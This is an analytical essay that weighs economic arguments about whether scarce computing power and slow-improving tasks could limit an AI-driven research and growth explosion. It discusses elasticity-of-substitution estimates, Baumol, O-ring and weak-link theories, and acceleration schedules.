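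The economist Charles Jones suggested a similar explanation for labour and capital in 2003, which the researcher Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If many extra workers arrive suddenly, they soon run short of machines, so σ is low. Over time, firms invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. This could explain why a production function with σ equal to 1 describes long-run growth well even though short-run estimates of σ are lower.

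Jones and Tonetti (2026) distinguish the elasticity of substitution between tasks from the elasticity between labour and capital. A farm needs tasks such as ploughing and planting in roughly fixed proportions, however long it has to adapt. The elasticity between labour and capital is higher because firms can switch a task from workers to machines when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates for labour and capital as an upper limit on σ between tasks, and use 0.3 for tasks in their simulations of future growth.

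The distinction matters for forecasts because long-run substitution happens only if someone finds a way to use the plentiful input for tasks that used to need the scarce one. Davidson argues that AI could make this happen unusually quickly. An AI laboratory that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would at first be short of computing power for experiments. But those researchers think fast, so they might reorganise the work in days or weeks, and σ would then appear close to 1 almost immediately.

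This argument assumes that thinking was the slow part of past adjustments, but much of the delay came from designing, building and installing new equipment. In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would have to find new methods that work on existing chips, and testing those methods would use some of the computing power they are trying to save.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

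σ matters most directly in AI research. Researchers need both ideas and computing power to test them. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in software increases the supply of thinking but not the number of chips. Sceptics say experiments will soon limit progress, while optimists reply that better thinkers can choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed of progress as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a constant, A is the quality of the algorithms, and F combines computing power for research with cognitive labour through the CES formula. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the speed of further progress, and a λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

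If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling when computing power is fixed. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, which would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier research found possible.

The estimate of σ assumes that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power. Computing power per employee should then rise as computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that increase indicates σ. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and provide 27 yearly observations.

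The first specification treats all computing power for research as equally useful. It gives σ = 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power and there would be no ceiling. The second specification counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

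The results differ because the price of a given calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while the cost of a large experiment rose. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it became cheaper, which suggests that it is a good substitute for staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments nearly as large became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

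Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first specification were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the equation shouldn't change the answer, but it changes the answer completely. For the second specification, they had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments in their data constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

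This assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second equation. Once the regression controls for computing power, the only remaining information about σ comes from how staff numbers moved with relative prices. The regression's close fit, which explains 98 percent of the variation, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

The one-third ratio is doubtful. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with Whitfill and Wu's one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

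| Data used | σ, all computing power | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all of these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. That is true of the second column of estimates, but the 0.89 in the first column falls below the dividing line of 1. With equal cost shares, it would imply a ceiling of roughly 300. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it is not statistically distinguishable from 1. The estimate for the years since 2020 is also too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

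Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive, which seems right. But the study does show that "computing power" is too vague a name for the scarce input. Anyone who claims that computing power will or won't limit AI research has to say whether progress depends on total calculations or on experiments close to the size of the largest models.

### Objections to borrowing estimates from factories

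Before Whitfill and Wu's study, sceptics had to borrow σ from other industries. The research organisation Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that if AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument with the CES formula. If thinking and computing power have equal shares, a σ of about 0.71 means that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today, however many automated researchers worked on it.

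A sixfold speed-up would not meet Davidson's definition of an explosion, which requires software improvements worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement normally takes ten and a half years. A sixfold speed-up would shorten this to 21 months, still too slow, while a 32-fold speed-up would meet the definition by shortening it to about four months.

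The conclusion depends on the starting rate as well as on σ. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement is only five years of ordinary progress. Even the lower ceiling would allow it within a year if further improvements didn't become harder to find.

Davidson has several reasons for thinking that σ is higher in AI research than in factories. One is how far the existing estimates must be extrapolated. In typical studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. In the formula with equal shares, doubling labour alone raises output by 38 percent if σ is 0.71 and by 41 percent if σ is 1. The two curves are almost identical over the range that economists observe,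 but if labour alone keeps growing, output can never exceed 5.7 times its initial level when σ is 0.71, while it has no limit when σ is 1.

A sceptic can accept this objection. If nobody knows the shape of the curve far outside the data, the true ceiling could be lower than the CES formula predicts as well as higher. It would be lower, for example, if σ fell as thinking became extremely plentiful. The objection therefore justifies a wide range for σ, but not a higher estimate.

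#### Smarter researchers

Factory studies measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI systems that do research could also become smarter and faster. Tadepalli similarly points out that, in standard models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that adding up workers misses something important about talent.

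However, greater intelligence raises the ceiling only if it gets more out of each experiment. If one AI system simply does the work of a million ordinary researchers, L is a million times larger but the ceiling stays where it was. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from ten has in effect multiplied K by ten, which raises the ceiling tenfold.

Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee of a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. If that is right, matching the best people working today would already give the maximum speed-up that σ = 0.71 allows. It would be strange if intelligence beyond that level added nothing. However, the survey covered only eight researchers, and none of them has seen such a laboratory.

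Tests so far give a less favourable picture of AI systems' judgement. In one part of *MLS-Bench*, published in May 2026, AI agents had to improve the training of language models. Some got a fixed number of full-size runs, while others could divide the same amount of computing power among experiments of any size. More freedom generally led to worse results. The agents struggled to choose informative experiments and to learn from the outcomes. More recent models may do better, and the result is weak evidence about how a system much smarter than people would perform. But an AI system's ability to write excellent code does not guarantee good experimental judgement.

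#### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's most important objection may be that the scarce input isn't really fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. So a software intelligence explosion would increase both thinking and experiments, even with the same hardware.

Sceptics answer that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models. On this view, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments that laboratories can run, because laboratories use the savings to make their largest models more capable. Davidson offers two replies. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier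 experiments fell, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

The historical reply is weaker than it looks, because other inputs were also growing quickly. According to figures Tadepalli cites, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Large experiments could have been in short supply while progress stayed steady, because the extra staff partly made up for the shortage. The steady progress does count against a σ close to zero, though, since extra staff would then have achieved nothing.

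Barnett provides the best evidence on small experiments. He listed 36 innovations in the main training stage of two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop each one. About half took no more computing power than training GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A limit of eight modern AI chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

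These figures understate the computing power behind each innovation because Barnett counted only experiments in the original publications, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. Among innovations that needed significant computing power, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. This may be because larger models require larger experiments, or because researchers use whatever computing power they have. Barnett found that the computing power used in experiments rose with the hardware available, which fits either explanation.

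Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Tadepalli summarises, supports the sceptics more strongly. They attributed a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to specific innovations. Changes whose benefit depends on model size accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. A single small experiment would have missed most of the benefit of the size-dependent changes. Still, researchers can compare models of several small sizes and extend the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

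Extrapolating from small experiments would remove the ceiling only if the ability to extrapolate kept improving. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their model as a multiplier. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed multiplier raises the ceiling once and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. An optimist therefore needs evidence that the smallest useful experiment is shrinking relative to the largest models, and Barnett's data don't settle whether it is.

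#### Implausibly low ceilings

Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum speed-up that extra researchers could produce. He asks how much faster software would improve if a laboratory suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers. They could design better experiments, stop failing experiments early, optimise every part of the software and invent new approaches. Davidson finds a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible and one of less than 30 times somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1.

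This is a useful check on the formula, but it relies on the same intuition the two sides disagree about. A sceptic who thinks experiments limit progress will not be surprised by a ceiling of six. Davidson acknowledges that sceptics could defend a low maximum speed, and that the idea deserves more study.

Davidson's figures also assume that thinking and computing power start with equal shares of cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, σ = 0.83 gives a ceiling of only 7.6, which Davidson would consider implausible. A ceiling of 30 would require σ of about 0.89. Anybody who uses this argument should state the cost share as well as σ, because the σ implied by a given intuition about speed depends on that share.

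Davidson adds that within his preferred range, the exact value of σ hardly matters until the supply of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula doesn't quite support this. With equal shares and a thousand times as much thinking, progress is about 10 times faster if σ is 0.83 and 32 times faster if it is 1. That difference could determine whether the result meets his definition of an explosion.

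#### Several routes to progress

The CES formula with σ below 1 treats every input as essential, but Davidson suggests that progress in AI may need only one successful route. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, collect better data, or build better software around existing models. If one of these routes needs little computing power, researchers will switch to it. The overall σ would then be closer to the best route's σ than to the average across routes.

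One route to progress can replace another if the two are true alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, a route may have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. Second, the routes may be complements. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double. In both cases, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

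These objections make a reasonable case that σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing, mainly because researchers can redesign their experiments more freely than a factory can redesign its machines. They don't establish that σ is as high as 0.83. Davidson himself gives a software intelligence explosion only a 10 to 40 percent chance despite limited computing power. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two members of Cunningham's group found the evidence for each proposed bottleneck, including experiments, less than overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

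Tadepalli recently simulated AI research with σ anywhere from 0 to 0.83. Uncertainty about σ accounted for only 2 percent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, while uncertainty about how fast AI becomes cheaper to run accounted for 45 percent. This result has no bearing on the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments, because σ in his model describes how research tasks combine when AI does some and people do the rest. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

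### Measuring the number directly

A controlled experiment could measure σ better than price data, which measure it only indirectly. Teams of researchers could work on the same problems with either a normal or a tenfold supply of thinking and either a normal or a tenfold supply of computing power. Assigning teams to the four combinations at random would keep the better teams from systematically getting more computing power.

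The important comparison is how much extra thinking helps at each level of computing power. Suppose that the inputs have equal shares and that increasing both tenfold increases progress tenfold. The CES formula then predicts the following:

| σ | Gain from ten times the thinking, normal computing power | Gain from ten times the thinking, tenfold computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
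| 1.00 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.00 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

σ is below 1 if extra thinking is worth more when computing power is plentiful, and above 1 if it is worth less. Researchers would need to vary both inputs to test this, because an experiment that varies only computing power cannot show whether thinking could have replaced it. They would also need to repeat the test with larger models, because σ could be high for small experiments and low for those near the frontier.

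Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. As of late 2026, no results from such a trial appear to be public. Several new tests of AI agents are similar, but each leaves out part of the design.

*RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI agents do AI research, lets experimenters change an agent's total budget while keeping everything else the same. The agent divides this budget among producing data, training models and evaluating them. Running agents of different ability at several budgets would vary both inputs. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, separates the two inputs more cleanly. One AI system chooses and interprets the experiments, and another writes and runs the code. But each run gets the same 40 hours on one advanced chip, so measuring σ would require runs with other budgets.

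Existing results are only suggestive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that AI agents scored higher on research tasks in runs where they used more of their computing budget. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, when each run was compared only with others using the same agent and model. However, the agents chose how much to use, and an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer. Randomly assigning the amount of computing used in each run would remove that problem.

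AI companies could supply better evidence than any of these tests, because only they can run many experiments near the size of the largest models. They could give randomly chosen teams more computing power or more AI assistance for a few months and record the resulting improvements. Cunningham and colleagues ask only for yearly figures on how much the companies spend on experiments and on running AI for research. Even these figures would replace the one-third ratio on which Whitfill and Wu's estimates rest.

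## Baumol, O-ring and weak-link arguments

Sceptics seldom argue directly for a low σ. They more often cite Baumol's cost disease, the O-ring theory or weak links, sometimes as if they were the same idea. All three concern what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion, Jones and Jones put it. But they start from different premises and lead to different conclusions about growth.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
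|---|---|---|
| Baumol | Some sectors improve much faster than others. As their products get cheaper, people spend a growing share of income on the slow sectors. | Total growth falls towards the rate of the slow sectors. |
| O-ring | A product needs many steps, and their qualities multiply. Extra quantity cannot make up for poor quality. | One bad step destroys much of the value of all the others. |
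| Weak links | Every task is essential (σ between tasks is below 1). AI makes some tasks unlimited and leaves the rest unchanged. | Output has a ceiling, which depends on σ and on the cost share of the improved tasks. |

The weak-link argument implies a limit on output. Baumol's argument is about the growth rate and implies no such limit, while the O-ring argument implies one only where quality has a maximum.

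### Spending that drifts towards slow sectors

William Baumol observed in 1967 that production in rich countries moves towards services whose productivity improves slowly. An economy's productivity growth is roughly the average of its sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it falls as the slow sectors' share rises.

Suppose an economy consists of software and care homes, each initially with half of all spending. Productivity grows at 20 percent a year in software and 1 percent in care, with continuous compounding. Labour is the only input, so software gets steadily cheaper relative to care. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily consumers replace one product with the other, is 0.5. Consumers buy more software as its price falls, but its share of their spending still shrinks, so workers move from software to care homes.

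If s is software's share of spending, total growth is s × 20% + (1 − s) × 1%.

| Year | Software's share of spending | Total growth | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 28% | 6.3% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 13% | 3.5% | 3.7 |
| 30 | 5% | 2.0% | 4.8 |

Growth falls towards 1 percent a year, but output keeps rising. After thirty years it is 4.8 times its initial level, compared with 1.35 times if both sectors had improved at 1 percent a year. The slowdown also depends on σ. If σ were 1, each sector would keep half of all spending and growth would stay at 10.5 percent. If σ were 2, consumers would shift their spending towards cheap software, and growth would rise to about 17.5 percent within ten years.

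American history fits the low-σ version. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found that technologically stagnant US industries had rising relative prices and falling relative output from 1948 to 2001. Their share of the economy grew, which tended to lower overall productivity growth.

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, measured this drag. They calculated that total factor productivity would have grown by 0.81 percent a year from 1949 to 2019 if each of 63 industries had kept its average share of output from 1948 to 1952. Actual growth was 0.57 percent a year. The drag of 0.24 points removed almost a third of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. Without it, productivity in 2019 would have been 18 percent higher. The drag was largest in the 1980s, at 0.48 points, and fell to 0.13 points in the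 2010s.

Duernecker and colleagues expect a smaller drag in future, partly because goods now make up only about a fifth of the American economy, so little production is left to move from goods to services. They also find that fast-improving and slow-improving services are substitutes. In their model, if productivity in the slow services lags too far behind, their prices rise so much that households turn to other services, and the slow ones eventually lose their share of spending, even though people want more of them as they get richer. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, also concludes that the effect matters less as economies develop. But Şen attributes only a small share of the past productivity slowdown to cost disease, whereas Duernecker and colleagues call it a major contributor.

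The size of the drag in the past is a poor guide to its size under AI, because the drag depends on the gap between fast and slow sectors. In the example, the gap is 19 percentage points and the drag reaches 4.2 points within ten years. But the drag can become this large only if AI first makes growth very fast, and even after ten years the economy in the example grows about three times as fast as the American economy normally does. Baumol's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a burst of growth to fade than to expect it never to begin.

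### Uneven progress among suppliers

A slow industry may also hold back innovation in other industries. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) argues that an industry innovates faster when all its inputs improve together. Better engine software and sensors do little for an electric car whose battery has not improved. In Baumol's argument, a slow sector lowers average growth because its share of the economy rises, whereas here it slows growth in the industries that buy from it.

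Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether industries improve more slowly when their suppliers improve unevenly, using data on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For example, if one manufacturer's suppliers all improve by 2 percent a year, while half of another's improve by 4 percent and half not at all, the average is the same but the theory predicts that the second manufacturer will improve more slowly. Doubling the variance of suppliers' productivity growth was associated with about 0.9 points less growth a year for the industry they supplied. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast from 1997 to 2007 if this variance had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level.

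If this is right, AI that transforms software but barely affects chemistry could raise growth less than expected. But the estimate compares industries whose suppliers have the same average growth. AI that speeds up one supplier raises the average as well as the variance, so the net effect could still be positive.

The finding also depends heavily on the data. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the productivity figures behind it differ greatly from those in other datasets. They repeated the analysis with better but less detailed industry data and found that unbalanced innovation was, if anything, good for growth. Acemoglu and colleagues' model allows for this, because uneven progress does no harm if an industry's innovation depends mainly on its most advanced inputs. Fernald and Piga call the harmful effect an intriguing conjecture rather than a proven fact,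 which is fair given that the two analyses point in opposite directions.

The theory could also support optimism. Acemoglu and colleagues list pharmaceutical preparation and basic inorganic chemicals among the leading bottlenecks. They calculate that shifting some productivity growth from the ten fastest-improving industries to the slower half would have added 0.6 points to manufacturing's annual growth, without raising suppliers' average growth. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes their prediction that if lagging industries catch up, "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity should ensue". So using AI to improve drugmaking and chemistry might do more for growth than further gains in software would.

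### One bad step

The O-ring theory takes its name from the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger and destroyed a craft with thousands of other components. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used it to explain why small differences in workers' skill can produce large differences in income between countries. His production function is:

y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

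Here y is expected output, k is capital and n is the number of tasks. B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the quality of one task, measured as the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who takes 5 percent off the value of each.

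Consider a product that needs ten tasks:

| Case | Quality of nine tasks | Quality of the tenth | Value of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks done well | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| One task done badly | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| AI perfects the other nine | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Perfecting nine of the tasks raises the product's value by 59 percent, even though the tenth is still done badly. If the worst performer set the level of output, value would be 50 percent in both of the last two rows and AI would add nothing. That stronger assumption describes a fixed recipe (σ = 0), like the one in the battery laboratory. In Kremer's model, improving any task by 10 percent raises output by 10 percent, whether that task is the best or the worst.

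Multiplication therefore behaves like the case of σ = 1, in which no input limits the others, and doesn't create a ceiling by itself. The ceiling in the table exists because no task can be done more than perfectly. That limit is realistic for fitting a seal, but less so for designing a drug, where a better design can keep adding value. Jones and Tonetti describe their tasks as weak links in Kremer's sense, but they set σ below 1, so improvements to already plentiful tasks are worth less and less.

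Kremer's O-ring function can imply fast growth as well as slow growth. A process of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, succeeds 37 percent of the time. Raising each step to 99.9 percent brings this to 90 percent. AI could therefore raise output about 2.5-fold by removing small errors, but only if it improved every step.

Kremer's claim that quantity cannot replace quality is the more serious problem for optimists. Two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, and a thousand copies of an unreliable AI system may likewise not replace one reliable expert. However, Kremer also assumes that firms can repeat the whole process as often as they like. At a success rate of 37 percent, a firm needs about 2.7 attempts for each good product. That is acceptable for a computer program that the firm can test automatically, but not for a space shuttle. The O-ring argument is strongest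 where attempts are expensive or failures are hard to recognise.

Firms can also limit the damage from mistakes by giving the final stages to their best workers. In another version of the model, workers inspect the product after each stage and discard defective items, so a late mistake wastes more work than an early one. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. An office could likewise give AI the early drafts and keep its most reliable people for the last revision.

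### Time freed for the remaining tasks

Automation may also improve the tasks that AI cannot do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

Suppose a worker spends eight hours on four tasks, two hours on each, and quality is proportional to time. A machine then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. Each remaining task gets two hours and forty minutes, so its quality rises by a third. Because the three gains multiply, output becomes about 2.4 times as valuable. Counting only the saved quarter of the working day would give an increase of just a third. The firm would gain even if the machine did its task a little less than half as well as the worker.

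The gain is smaller if extra time improves quality less. If quality rises with the square root of time, for example, output becomes only about 1.5 times as valuable. The gain also stops once a worker spends the whole day on one task, because there is no more time to add. A weak link that improves for this reason can raise the ceiling but won't keep raising it year after year.

Gans and Goldfarb draw conclusions about jobs from a theoretical model. In it, automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if the technology improves smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that if a job's tasks are complements, common measures of its exposure to AI, which add up the tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

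In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can devote more care to strategy. He notes that the freed time has value only if clients want better or more legal work. Otherwise the same work may need fewer lawyers. Radiology is a hopeful precedent. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that there are now more of them and they earn more. This fits the model, though demand for scans could have grown for other reasons.

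### Unlimited software and unlimited thought

Of the three arguments, only the weak-link one gives an explicit ceiling on output. Jones illustrates the argument with computers, which can invert a matrix almost instantly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He and Tonetti calculated how much output would rise if a set of tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same.

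Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula, with the improved tasks' share of output as the cost share. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited software would add about 2 percent to output if σ is 0.5. Labour receives about two thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer. Unlimited cognitive work of this kind would add 18 percent to output if σ is 0.3 (19 percent on exact arithmetic) and 50 percent if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

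| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (33% of output) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| Cognitive work, if displaced workers move to physical tasks | 1.48 | 2.00 | 4.7 |

The figures are multiples of current output. In the first two rows, displaced workers stay idle. In the third, they all take up physical work and do it as well as the people already there, which doubles the supply of physical labour. This assumption is generous, because retrained workers may be less skilled. But the third row shows that the 18 percent figure depends on idle workers as well as on a low σ. With σ at 0.3, putting displaced workers to work more than doubles the gain.

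In the same formula with σ at 0.3, unlimited software would add less than 1 percent to output, but removing 90 percent of existing software would cut output by about half. Software can therefore be vital even though more of it would add little. The small gain means that the economy already has nearly as much software as it can use for its current tasks.

### Whether the tasks stay the same

The ceiling calculation applies to a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people only invent new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They assume this because if every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output, since it is another potential bottleneck. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks. It was much more complicated and produced many of the same predictions.

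Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) identifies the fixed list as one of Jones's central assumptions. The history of GPS gives some reason to doubt it. The American military built the satellite positioning system for its own use, and the government opened it to the public in 1983. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how it later made ride-hailing and precision agriculture possible. An estimate of the ceiling based on the uses of navigation in 1983 would have omitted both. However, new products bring their own weak links, such as the drivers that ride-hailing still needed.

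Jobs also change when AI takes over some of their tasks. Gans suggests that if AI reads scans, a hospital might combine the radiologist's remaining work with supervision of the AI, or divide it between two specialists. A forecast that only removes automated tasks from existing jobs would miss this reorganisation, so it could be too low or too high, depending on whether the new arrangement works better and how much supervision the AI needs.

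### Whether the slow task stays slow

Jones and Tonetti's historical research suggests that overcoming weak links was the main source of past growth. They estimate that machines performed about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had improved as they did but taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have been lost. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss would still be at least 57 percent.

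These results depend on an unusual measurement, for which Jones and Tonetti had an AI research tool list each sector's tasks and judge when machines took them over. If automation was actually half as fast as measured, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general pattern is plausible, but the precise share of growth is much less certain.

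Some slow tasks may stay with people for a long time. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Even if tasks that stayed unchanged made up only 5 percent of costs and everything else became unlimited, they would cap output at 3.6 times its current level with σ at 0.3 and 20 times with σ at 0.5.

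Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will arrive. The weakest step in this forecast is extending rapid progress on computer tasks to physical ones, because robots also need better hardware. Bayesian Investor also says that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That is wrong if energy or another input becomes scarce, as the same post expects, because σ then describes how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

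In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects, much as Besiroglu did, that companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. The history of batteries shows that such research can remove a bottleneck, but not always within ten years, even when the incentive is strong. Researchers invented the lithium-ion battery in 1973 and refined it in the 1980s, and it eventually made mass-produced electric cars possible. But the Toyota Prius of 1997 still used an older type of battery and relied mainly on petrol.

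Firms may also give AI a task that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies production as a sequence of necessary steps. Suppose AI is better at writing a report and formatting it, but a person is better at choosing the charts. Having a person choose the charts adds two handovers, each of which takes time. The firm may do better by letting AI complete the whole sequence and checking the result once.

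Demirer and colleagues found patterns in existing AI use that fit this model. AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring steps. So a task may not remain a human bottleneck even if people are still better at it. However, where qualities multiply, as in Kremer's function, accepting worse charts reduces the value of the entire report.

### Whether today's cost shares are the right ones

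The 2 percent figure for software is a rough proxy from official data on publishing industries, which include software companies but not programmers who work for banks or carmakers. More importantly, it covers only what software does now. If cheap software starts to do work that people now do, the relevant share also includes those people's wages. The cognitive-work calculation is meant to include them, but its one-third share depends on the assumption that half of labour income pays for such tasks.

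Cost shares also change as automation proceeds. Suppose cognitive work, physical work and capital each start with a third of costs, σ is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle. Making physical work unlimited today would raise output by 50 percent. If cognitive work became unlimited first, physical work's share would rise to half, and making it unlimited would then double output. This rise in share is the Baumol effect, and it increases the reward for automating whatever remains slow. A calculation based on today's shares is accurate for a single change but understates the value of later ones.

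An input can also be worth more to society than firms pay for it. Researchers' pay is a small part of national income, but a discovery can raise output in many firms that never paid for it. The static calculations leave out these gains. They are also of little use for assessing cheap parts whose failure would be disastrous, because the price of an O-ring doesn't reflect the damage from losing a shuttle.

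The share of income paid to computers is one way to track these changes. With σ at 0.5, unlimited computing for the same tasks would have raised output by 4.5 percent around 2000, when computers received 4.3 percent of American business income. At the recent share of 3.0 percent, it would raise output by only 3.1 percent. The data come from a 2024 release, so they largely predate the recent surge in data-centre investment. If AI is now taking over tasks faster than computing becomes cheaper, the share should start to rise. A spending boom could also raise it temporarily without lasting automation, as may have happened in the late 1990s, so a rise would be convincing evidence of automation only if it continued after the boom ended.

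## When a bottleneck slows growth and when it stops acceleration

The ceilings calculated so far apply to a single improvement with everything else held fixed. In a takeoff, improvements would reinforce one another. Better machines raise output, a richer economy spends more on research, research improves the machines further, and firms then give them more tasks. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. A bottleneck can slow every cycle without stopping acceleration, as long as each cycle still takes less time than the one before.

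### Constant and growing handicaps

Suppose that AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the last. Obstacles could change this schedule in several ways:

| Obstacle | Months for doublings 1 to 5 | Time for an endless series of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 5 years |
| A single delay of one year | 12, 21.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 6 years |
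| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 18, 14.4, 11.5, 9.2, 7.4 | 7.5 years |
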